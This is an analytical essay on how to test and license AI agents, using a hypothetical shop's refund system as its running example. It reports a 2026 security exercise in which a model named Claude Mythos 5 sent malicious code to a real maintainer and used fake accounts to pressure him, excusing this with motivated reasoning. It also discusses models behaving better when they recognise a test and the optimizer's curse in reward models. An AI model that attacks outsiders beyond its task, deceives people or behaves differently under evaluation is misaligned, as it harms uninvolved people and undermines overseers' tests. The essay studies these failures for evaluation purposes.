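Sometimes these mechanisms reinforce each other. When Claude 3.5 had to name Michael Jordan's sport, words such as "plays" raised the scores of sports in general, while his name raised the score of basketball. In other cases the mechanisms conflict. Researchers studying logical arguments found a circuit that correctly processed an argument's form, but other mechanisms that responded to the plausibility of its statements could override it. The models were less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than one that all apples are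 fruits. Othello-GPT also has crude rules, including units that track how late it is in the game and then favour squares at the edge.

These mechanisms are partly separable. Beckmann and Queloz describe a study that ranked the parts of a model by how much small changes to them raised its average error across many inputs. Removing the lowest-ranked parts stopped the model from reciting texts word for word and made it worse at answering factual questions from memory, but left its logical reasoning largely intact.

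The shop therefore needs to know which mechanism decides each complaint, not just that the right rule is somewhere in the network. Suppose the system contains both the correct rule and a shortcut that flags any two equal amounts on the same day. The two give different answers on 5 per cent of complaints, and the system follows the shortcut in a fifth of those cases, so it is wrong on 1 per cent of all complaints. During a sale, many customers buy two of the same thing, and the share of complaints on which the answers differ rises to 30 per cent. If the system still follows the shortcut in a fifth of those cases, its accuracy falls to 94 per cent and no longer exceeds the shop's standard, even though a probe could read the correct rule's output perfectly throughout.

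Finding the shortcut would still help the shop decide what to test. It could write two hundred complaints for which the rules give different answers, like the one about the two lamps, and count how often the system follows the shortcut. An examiner who didn't know about the shortcut might include only a handful of such complaints.

### Accurate orbits, nonsensical forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether networks that predict well have learned the structure behind their predictions. They trained a network on a few examples of a new task and studied how it extended them to other cases. They call this method an *inductive bias probe*, though it doesn't read activations.

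Let $\phi(x)$ be the true state behind an input, such as the board that results from a list of moves, and let $\hat{m}_D(x)$ be the network's answer after training on a small dataset $D$. In the simplest version, the answers are yes or no, and the researchers measure two things:

$$P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big) \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

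The first score is high if the network gives the same answer whenever the state is the same, and the second is high if it tends to give different answers when the states differ. Both are necessary because a network that always outputs "no" scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

One of their networks learned to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. The researchers then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which depends only on the two masses and the distance between them. Its force predictions were poor. When software searched for the formula that best described them, it returned nonsense such as $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, with a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. The same software found Newton's law every time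 when it was applied to the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and speeds.

The Othello results are similar. With both measures rescaled so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.70 on the first and 0.62 on the second. The same network without training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game hadn't made it rely more on the board. The trained networks tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained them to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced one with some discs wrong but exactly the right set of legal moves.

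This finding can be true even though probes read the board with over 99 per cent accuracy. The probes and edits show that a network can use the board to choose moves, while Vafa and colleagues show that it may not use the board when it learns something else. Their Othello test is rather artificial, since it assigns yes or no to each board at random and gives the network only 100 examples to learn from. The physics result is harder to dismiss, because a network that had discovered Newton's mechanics should easily learn to predict force. Still, these were small networks trained on a single kind of data, unlike large language models, whose training text includes Newton's law many times.

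Networks that scored better on the measure were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as reporting which colour had more discs. The shop could apply the same idea to instalments by giving its system ten sample rulings under the planned policy. It could then check whether complaints with the same facts in different words get the same verdict, and whether changing a relevant fact changes the verdict.

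### Predicting failures that tests miss

For a licence, the most valuable internal measure would warn of failures that ordinary tests had missed. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) come closest to such a measure in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one of their five tasks, a model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. They started from an established account of how the model solves such questions, including where it stores intermediate results, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. Then they changed an irrelevant detail, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, which made the model less accurate.

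To predict whether an answer to one of these altered questions was right, they copied the intermediate result into the model's processing of familiar questions. If this produced the same answer the model had given to the altered question, the model was probably still using its normal method, so they predicted that the answer was right. If not, the model had probably reached its answer some other way, so they trusted the answer less. This method improved the average AUC by 13.84 per cent over earlier ones, which relied on the model's confidence or on activations with no known role in the answer.

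The shop could use such a method to decide which complaints to send to an employee. But someone must first work out how the model solves the task, and nobody has done that for duplicate charges. The method also ranks answers by risk but does not show how many are wrong. Huang and colleagues compared it with other ways of predicting errors from the model's confidence or activations, but did not compare it with the obvious alternative of marking a few hundred answers to the new kind of question.

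A more convincing experiment would start with systems that ordinary tests can't distinguish. Suppose 40 refund systems have all passed the same long test on past complaints. Before anyone tests them on complaints about instalments, researchers inspect their networks and name 12 that they expect to fail on these. Ten of the 40 then fail, including 8 of the 12 named. The failure rate is 67 per cent among the named systems and 7 per cent among the rest. If forecasters who saw only the systems' answers did clearly worse, and the result was repeated on the next generation of models, the internal measure would have provided information that the tests had not.

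Nobody seems to have published such a result for large language models. The grokking experiment is a partial precedent, since measures of the network's internals improved before its accuracy on new sums did. But those measures predicted a success, and the researchers already understood the network's method. Most companies also keep the weights of their leading models private, so a shop that rents one can't inspect it and would have to rely on the developer or an outside evaluator with access.

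Even the imaginary experiment wouldn't justify skipping the test on instalments, because two of the 28 systems that the researchers cleared later failed. The shop should write more test questions if an inspection finds a shortcut, but it shouldn't write fewer if the inspection finds the right rule.

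## Why a system that understands may still act wrongly

A refund system can contain the right rule, apply it correctly to every test question and still issue wrong refunds. It may reach the right verdict and then do something else. It may act to please customers when the shop wants correct refunds. Or it may search so many options that it picks one it has misjudged. A grade of understanding doesn't cover any of these failures, and each needs its own test.

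### Right calculation, wrong button

The *knowing-doing gap* is the difference between what a system says is right when asked and what it does when acting. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured it in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with a gambling game. The player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible from a row of buttons, each of which pays out random amounts around its own average. A player who keeps pressing the best button found so far may never find a better one.

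A well-known strategy gives every button a value and presses the one with the highest. In one common form, the value of button $a$ is

$$\bar{r}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{N_a}},$$

where $\bar{r}_a$ is the button's average payout so far, $t$ is the total number of presses and $N_a$ is the number of presses on that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. It is unlimited for an untried button, so the strategy tries every button once before it repeats any.

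Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized Google model from 2024, to write out this strategy, calculate the values and then act on them. Over 64 games, the model worked out the right button 87 per cent of the time, but when it did, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time. In 58 per cent of those cases (64 per cent in the paper's introduction), it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

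Under the researchers' definitions, these two choices can differ only when the right button is untried. So the model mostly failed by working out that it should try a new button and then pressing a familiar one. When the researchers had it try every button at the start, it came close to matching the strategy. Training also helped a much smaller Gemma model, which explored more after the researchers rewarded it for its payouts. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share of buttons it tried from about 50 to 70 per cent.

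These models are old and the game is a toy, so the percentages don't indicate how a current system would perform. The gap still exists, though. Opus 5 approved overloaded beams that it could reject when asked a short question.

Even a small gap matters for a licence. Let $k$ be the chance that the refund system's stated verdict is right, and $f$ the chance that its action follows the verdict. If it can only refund or refuse, its action is right with probability

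$$kf + (1-k)(1-f).$$

With $k$ at 99 per cent and $f$ at 95 per cent, this is 94.1 per cent, which barely meets the standard for £50 refunds. If $f$ falls to 90 per cent, it is 89.2 per cent and the system fails the standard. A quiz measures only $k$, so the shop's tests with the real refund tool should include complaints where the right action is one the system rarely takes, such as asking the customer for a missing record.

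### A model that kept attacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found a far more serious gap in July 2026. In a security exercise, it had asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times, and in ten of them a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions.

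UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The code never entered the project, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the institute's admission that these choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

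In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation to find out whether the model knew it was attacking a real person. They took a summary of the model's work up to just before it submitted the code and added as many as 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. In some runs they had Mythos 5 continue the task from this summary. In others they gave it the same summary and asked directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

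After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section explicitly saying "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. A shop should state a limit outright wherever it can, rather than expect the system to infer the limit from what it understands. But three failures in 25 would be far too many for anything dangerous.

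Other models showed the same gap as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

A model could behave this way because it never considers harm while working, or because it considers harm and dismisses it. Anthropic draws a similar distinction in its research between failing to recognise a harm and recognising it but proceeding anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of both. Depending on the model, the models reasoned explicitly about harm in 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they attacked, so in many runs their written reasoning did not mention the knowledge they could supply when asked.

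Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was a simulated character, and its arguments were poor. In one, it reasoned that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Honest mistakes should sometimes support the conclusion that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

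The institute concluded that Mythos 5 had probably engaged in *motivated reasoning*, in which the conclusion that lets the task continue influences how the model treats the evidence. It also suspected that Anthropic's training had carried over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. It couldn't confirm this without details of the training.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic similarly attributes this incident and three others to weak operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Its later *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs. The company called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny.

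### Whether newer models behave better

Järviniemi and colleagues also placed eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios, several times each, and counted how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
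| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's got worse from one release to the next. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported the rise for GPT-6 Astra. But that model's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs it correctly stated in its reasoning that its tools were returning invented results.

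A low attack rate can also reflect practical obstacles rather than an objection to attacking. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but the main reasons it gave were practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mainly said that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 also often continued the attack in the replay of the original incident, where much of the preparation was already done. A more capable model with the same inclinations might well have succeeded in the new scenarios.

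XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports two possible explanations for the improvement in the newer Claude models. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while the institute can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. The institute's caution seems justified, because the newer models much more often raised the possibility that their behaviour was being tested than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs.

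The trend has continued since. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32 per cent for Opus 5, signs inside the network linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. cheema points out that these percentages don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

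Test results could be much weaker evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested. If 300 independent runs contain no attacks, the true attack rate is probably below 1 per cent. But suppose the model recognises 90 per cent of the runs as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30 runs then show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and its attack rate in such situations could be as high as 9.5 per cent.

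A shop testing a refund system can reduce this problem more easily than a security institute can, because its tests don't need to be simulations. The shop can give the system real complaints and the usual refund tool, then hold the payments without telling the system until an employee has reviewed them.

### Knowing what people want without aiming at it

A skilled fraudster understands duplicate charges at least as well as an honest clerk, and would get full marks on any test of the concept. A refund system trained on customer ratings might likewise recognise every duplicate and still refund anyone who sounds likely to complain. Its actions would fit its knowledge, but they would serve an aim the shop doesn't share.

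People sometimes argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine couldn't go wrong like this. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* gives an example from a public debate on AI risk. An AI asked to fix climate change might decide to eliminate humans because they cause the emissions. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that a machine smarter than humans in all respects would surely understand why people made the request.

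Rob Bensinger had answered this kind of reply in a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He argued that even a perfect understanding of a request helps only if the developers have made the machine act on it. He thought they would have to do so before the machine was intelligent enough to understand them. If they gave it the wrong aim, it might later work out exactly what they had meant and have no reason to adopt that aim instead.

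Language models seem to have weakened part of this argument. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already judge whether an outcome was good or bad about as well as most people, and that this was better news than Bensinger and others who worried about AI had led people to expect. Barnett accepted that a model might know what people value without sharing those values. He thought the news was good because developers, who had expected human values to be very hard to specify, now had a model that could judge outcomes by those values fairly accurately, and they could use its judgments to train other systems.

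Critics including Bensinger's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that they had always expected capable AI to understand human values. They thought the hard part was getting a system to aim at those values. They also doubted that a judge that works well on ordinary cases would remain reliable if a much more capable system searched for outcomes the judge would rate highly.

*The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* accepts that understanding doesn't supply a motive, but argues that developers can now use a system's understanding to give it one. Because networks learn fairly gradually, developers can pause training once the system understands a concept such as human flourishing, and connect its aims to that concept. Training a model on human judgements of its answers already does something like this, since a limited number of examples can draw on the large body of knowledge already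 in the model. An agent given its goals in plain English also relies on what its model has learned about the words. But the essay predicts that such methods will produce only a rough match with human values, and leaves open whether the match would hold after further learning or in unfamiliar situations.

Bensinger's main distinction still seems right, but his point about timing is out of date, because developers now shape the aims of systems that already understand a great deal. How well this works has to be tested, and the results so far are mixed. Mythos 5 could describe the attack as wrong but carried it out anyway. Later Claude models mostly refrained, though it is unclear whether better training is part of the reason.

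For the shop, this means testing the system's disposition as well as its knowledge. The shop could take 200 complaints that the system judges correctly when asked and present each one twice with the refund tool available, once as is and once with a reason to get the case wrong. That reason could be a customer threatening a bad review or a target for the number of cases closed by noon. Neither changes whether a charge is a duplicate, so the system's decisions should stay the same. If they differ, the pattern can suggest why. Random slips should produce both extra refunds and extra refusals, while a system that aims to please would produce mostly extra refunds.

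Some of the test cases should have no permitted solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs of the institute's security exercise where faulty instructions prohibited the intended route. The equivalent at the refund desk is a complaint that nobody could settle because the payment record is missing. The shop needs to know whether the system reports that it is stuck or invents a reason to close the case.

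### Searching for the best option

Suppose a system correctly classifies 99 per cent of duplicate payments and 99 per cent of legitimate ones. If half of the complaints it receives involve duplicates, 99 per cent of its refunds will be correct. The shop then asks it to search 100,000 past payments, of which 100 are duplicates, and refund every duplicate it finds. The system refunds 99 duplicates and 999 legitimate payments, so only 9 per cent of its refunds are correct. Its understanding hasn't changed, but it is now picking its own cases from a large pool of mostly legitimate payments.

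The same thing happens, less visibly, when a system chooses one option from many. Suppose the shop needs a refund rule for instalment plans. The system drafts 100 rules, estimates how much money each would save, and adopts the one with the highest estimate. Measure every amount relative to the average draft. Let $V$ be a draft's true saving, $\varepsilon$ the error in the estimate, and $S = V + \varepsilon$ the estimate itself. Suppose $V$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and follow the same bell curve. Among drafts with an estimate of $s$, the average true saving and the average error must add up to $s$:

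$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid S = s] = s.$$

Since nothing distinguishes $V$ from $\varepsilon$ in this set-up, the two averages must be equal, and so

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \frac{s}{2}.$$

If the system's errors have the same variance as the true savings, the chosen draft will save, on average, only half as much as the system estimated. In general, the fraction is $\sigma_V^2 / (\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2)$, where $\sigma_V^2$ is the variance of the true savings and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the errors. If the errors have a ninth of the variance of the true savings, the draft will save, on average, 90 per cent of the estimate.

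An ordinary test would not reveal this. If staff checked the estimates for a random sample of drafts, they would find some too high and some too low, with an average error of zero. But the winning draft is chosen for its high estimate, which is partly a sign of a large saving and partly of a large error in the draft's favour. Decision theorists call this effect the *optimizer's curse*.

In this example, searching more widely still helps, because the true saving rises along with the estimate. But a wider search can do damage if the system occasionally makes a very large mistake. Suppose the true savings and the ordinary errors each have a standard deviation of £1,000. Suppose also that the system misreads a loophole in one draft in a thousand, estimating a saving of £10,000 when the draft would lose £5,000.

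| Drafts | Highest estimate, no loopholes | True saving, no loopholes | Chance that a loophole wins | Average true saving, with loopholes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £2,180 | £1,090 | 1% | £1,030 |
| 100 | £3,550 | £1,770 | 10% | £1,130 |
| 1,000 | £4,580 | £2,290 | 63% | −£2,320 |

The shop gains a little by going from 10 drafts to 100, but loses a lot by going from 100 to 1,000. Checking 50 random drafts would probably not help, because there is about a 95 per cent chance that none would contain the loophole.

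In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in language models. A *reward model* is a network that learns from human preferences to score another model's answers. Asking people to score every answer would have been too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then selected answers that the smaller models scored highly and checked how the large one scored them.

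One of their methods was to generate $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. They measured how far this moves the answers from the model's usual ones by a distance $d$, where $d^2 = \ln n - (n-1)/n$, and found that the true score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depending on the reward model. The true score rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, and by twice that distance all of the gain has gone. The smaller model's own score keeps rising throughout, so someone watching only that score would see no reason to stop. Larger reward models and more training data made the problem less severe.

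Later researchers tried to stop the decline. Thomas Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that it helps to combine several reward models and give weight to the most pessimistic, or to penalise answers on which they disagree. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that such combinations reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the reward models often make the same mistakes. In 2024 Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed that the common practice of penalising a model for straying too far from its original behaviour works if very large errors are rare enough, but can fail completely if they aren't, as in the loophole example.

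These results matter for Barnett's hope of using a model's judgement of human values to train other systems. A judge that is right about nearly all ordinary outcomes could still be a poor target for a powerful search, because the search would look for the cases the judge gets wrong.

Selection may also partly explain what Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest, on evidence they describe as indirect, that training may have favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model complete the task, whether or not the evidence supports it. Training selects behaviour by its score, so if a false belief about what the exercise allowed often led to a completed task, training could have reinforced that belief. Something similar can happen within a single run. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed, then looked for other routes. An agent that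 keeps looking until it finds a route it considers acceptable is likely to end up with one it has wrongly judged acceptable.

So a grade earned on cases somebody else chose doesn't license the system to choose its own. If the shop wants the system to write refund rules or look for duplicates itself, staff should let it search as it would on the job and then check what it selects. This is slower than an ordinary test, because staff could check the system's estimates for all 100 drafts, but a search through those drafts gives them only one selection to check. The shop can also limit the search to ten drafts, or have the selected draft checked by someone who didn't help grade the drafts and is unlikely to overlook the same loophole.

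## Granting permission in stages and action by action

Human checking can be partial. The shop could have an employee approve every refund at first, relax this requirement as the system's record grows, and tighten it again if the record worsens. It could also check, for each refund, whether the system has confirmed the facts that refund depends on. Neither approach requires anyone to decide whether the system understands duplicate charges.

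### How hospitals trust trainees

In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed that supervisors ask which tasks they would trust a trainee doctor with, instead of whether the trainee is competent in general. He called these tasks *entrustable professional activities*. One might be assessing and treating patients with vertigo. For each task, a supervisor places the trainee at one of five levels:

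| Level | The trainee | A refund system at the same level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watches | Reads complaints but issues nothing |
| 2 | Acts under direct supervision | Drafts refunds for an employee to approve |
| 3 | Acts with a supervisor on call | Issues refunds and asks for help when unsure |
| 4 | Acts independently | Issues refunds, and staff check a sample later |
| 5 | Supervises junior trainees | Checks another system's refunds |

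A licence begins at level 3.

Trainees reach these levels sooner for some tasks than for others. *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities* found that 98 per cent of graduating paediatricians had reached the level for unsupervised practice in newborn care, but only 53 per cent had in behavioural and mental health. A single judgement of overall competence would either bar the remaining 47 per cent from unsupervised newborn care, though most were ready for it, or let them treat mental illness unsupervised before they were ready.

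One supervisor's rating is weak evidence, though. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency*, analysed 45,526 ratings of 466 trainee ear, nose and throat surgeons in Taiwan. Differences between trainees accounted for only 26.9 per cent of the variation. Some supervisors were stricter than others (10.8 per cent), and some rated particular trainees unusually high or low (10.4 per cent). Another 40.1 per cent came from the individual encounter or had no identified source. The researchers measured reliability as

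$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_T}{\sigma^2_T + \sigma^2_E},$$

where $\sigma^2_T$ is the variance between trainees and $\sigma^2_E$ is the error variance in a trainee's average rating. For one rating, $\Phi$ is about 0.27. The researchers project that it would reach 0.65 with ten well-spread ratings and 0.80 with 30 ratings from six supervisors, covering six tasks and four workplaces.

The number of supervisors matters as much as the number of ratings. More ratings from the same supervisor don't cancel out that supervisor's strictness or opinion of the trainee, so with only one supervisor, $\Phi$ could never exceed 26.9/48.1, or 0.56, on these figures. The 0.80 also describes a trainee's readiness across all the tasks together. The typical trainee had 87 ratings over eleven tasks, or about eight per task, which is little evidence for licensing a trainee to do any one of them.

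Supervisors' ratings are also least informative in the middle of the scale, where most of them fall. In *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance*, at least 83 per cent of the medical students trusted to work unsupervised had top ratings for skill, but so did 41 per cent of those trusted to write patient notes only if someone double-checked everything. Trainees' ratings of themselves don't resolve the uncertainty either. *Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment* found that trainees and supervisors gave the same rating on a nine-point scale only 32 per cent of the time, and that trainees rated themselves lower on average.

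The shop can check most refunds against its records, so it seldom has to rely on impressions. When it does, for example to judge how well the system explains a decision, it should ask several employees.

### Promotion and demotion for software

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose similar stages for AI agents, again separately for each skill. The agent first observes, then drafts work in isolation, then produces work that a human approves before it takes effect, and finally acts alone under monitoring. Let $\rho_t$ be the share of outputs that needed correction in the latest batch, and $\tau$ the highest share the organisation will accept. Once the agent is producing drafts, each promotion requires

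$$\rho_t < \rho_{t-3}, \qquad \rho_t \leq \tau \qquad \text{and} \qquad H = 1.$$

To be promoted, the agent must have a correction rate that is lower than it was three batches earlier and below a set limit, and a human must have authorised the promotion ($H = 1$). If the organisation has a validated way to score quality, enough of the outputs must also reach a minimum score. Demotion is automatic when the correction rate rises above a second limit or the inputs become too unfamiliar.

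This asymmetry suits the refund desk, because a late demotion leads to wrong refunds, while a late promotion takes up some staff time. But the first condition looks like a mistake, because a system that never needed a correction can't improve on zero and so would never qualify.

A system can easily meet the second condition by luck. Suppose the shop uses batches of 100 refunds and allows six corrections per batch. A system that is wrong 10 per cent of the time has about a 12 per cent chance of needing six or fewer in any one batch, but a 71 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten batches. Whoever authorises the promotion should therefore look at the whole record, not just the batch that qualified.

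Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. If the same system's reviewer catches only half of its mistakes, the recorded rate is about 5 per cent and the system seems to qualify. They recommend testing reviewers with planted cases. If the shop planted 40 wrong refunds and the reviewer caught 20, the shop should double the recorded rate to estimate the true rate.

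Their small pilot doesn't show whether the scheme works. It tested whether changing technique restored quality after the topics changed, but it didn't promote or demote any agent. It used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with another AI model as the judge.

Two other proposals from 2026 are also designs. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) describes three levels of authority for medical AI. A system may first flag problems, then make recommendations that a human reviews, and finally take limited actions in defined situations under continued supervision. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, would have an organisation write down an "operating envelope" of permitted actions and the conditions for referring a case to a human. They illustrate it with a fictional bank and say that others have yet to test whether it improves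 decisions. They add that it may be best to limit a system's independence permanently if that delivers the benefit at lower risk.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Some governments have already granted AI systems permission in stages. In January 2026 Utah announced a 12-month pilot in which a system from Doctronic would renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI take part legally in these medical decisions. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the law doesn't normally allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it wouldn't intervene.

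The system may renew only 192 drugs, all for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, and only if a clinician has already prescribed them (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). It checks for warning signs and drug interactions, and refers uncertain cases to a clinician.

The system can act independently only after physicians have reviewed its early decisions. Medical Economics (2026) reports that they must review the first 250 decisions in each class of drugs, while *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* gives the requirement as the first 250 patients. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs would average only about 1.3 patients per drug. Even if the system made no serious mistakes in 250 decisions in one class, we could be 95 per cent confident only that its rate of serious mistakes was no higher than 1.2 per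 cent.

At launch, Doctronic said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99 per cent of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, but reviewing physicians agreed with only 91 per cent of those recommendations, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports. The system referred the other 28 per cent of cases to a physician, according to TechTarget. So in about 6.5 per cent of all cases, the system recommended a renewal that a physician didn't endorse.

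The two percentages don't necessarily conflict, because matching a treatment plan and deciding on a renewal are different tasks. That difference is a reason not to license renewals on evidence about treatment plans. The system also wasn't necessarily wrong in the 9 per cent of cases without agreement, since physicians disagree with one another too. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. The pilot was still in its first phase, with physicians checking every recommendation, so these results don't show what happens once that checking stops.

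### Taking back part of a licence

Regulators can also narrow a licence after granting it. Suppose a company is allowed to run driverless taxis on city streets and freeways, and several of its cars drive into a stretch of freeway closed for construction. The regulator could bar the cars from freeways but let them keep carrying passengers on city streets.

The restriction could be sensible even if the cars crashed far less often than human drivers overall, because their average crash rate over all miles is weak evidence of how they handle construction closures on freeways. Several cars made the same mistake, which would also suggest a shared weakness rather than unrelated errors. After a run of wrong refunds on temporary holds, the shop could likewise withdraw permission for holds and leave the rest of the licence in place.

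### Permission for a single action

Staged permission still depends on averages, even if each covers only one task. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a standard for individual actions. When someone asks an agent to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", the request implies that there is exactly one such reservation. If there are two, the agent may cancel the wrong person's flight.

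Let $\Pi(u)$ be the set of claims that a request $u$ takes for granted or states. Then

$$a \text{ is licensed} \iff \Pi(u) \subseteq \text{Settled} \cup \text{Resolved} \cup \text{Disclosed}.$$

In words, the agent may take action $a$ only if every claim is in one of three states:

- *Settled*: the claim is true in every situation that fits what the agent has seen, as when a complete list contains one reservation.
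- *Resolved*: the agent asked the user about the claim, and the user confirmed it or authorised the action anyway.
- *Disclosed*: the agent told the user about the doubt while the action could still be undone.

"Licensed" here applies to one action, whereas the shop's licence covers a whole class. The shop could combine the two by letting the system issue refunds without approval provided that each one meets this standard. For a customer who wants a refund of a duplicate charge for a lamp, the claims might be:

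| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The account belongs to the person writing | A login, or a detail that only the owner should know |
| The customer bought one lamp | A complete list of orders |
| Both payments went through | The final status of each payment |
| Nobody has returned the money yet | The shop's refunds and the bank's reversals |

A grade for the concept wouldn't cover the first claim or the last.

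The shop needs to change the standard before using it, so that only an employee can decide whether a charge was a duplicate. In Zhao and colleagues' examples, the user is entitled to decide which reservation to cancel, but a customer seeking a refund isn't entitled to decide whether they were charged twice.

### What agents check before they act

To find out whether agents meet the standard, Zhao and colleagues gave them 16 tasks like the flight cancellation and varied what the search tool returned. The table shows how often the agents went ahead:

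| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, looked up the second record whenever the tool gave a count. The earlier agents often didn't, although most could report the count when asked. An extra instruction to do only what the user's words authorised cut the earlier agents' rate from 54 to 9 per cent, but also made them act less often when there was only one record.

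Better models would not fix the second row. If an agent sees the same information whether one record matches or two, it must act equally often in both cases until it asks someone. A vague warning isn't much better, because the newest models then mostly held back even when only one record existed. An agent can act when one record matches and ask when two do only if the tool shows how many there are.

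The third route, disclosure, rarely worked. When the researchers made the action reversible for 13 earlier agents, 12 acted despite a count of two, and 11 of them told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted. So the shop can't assume that a system will disclose its doubt about a refund just because the refund can be cancelled.

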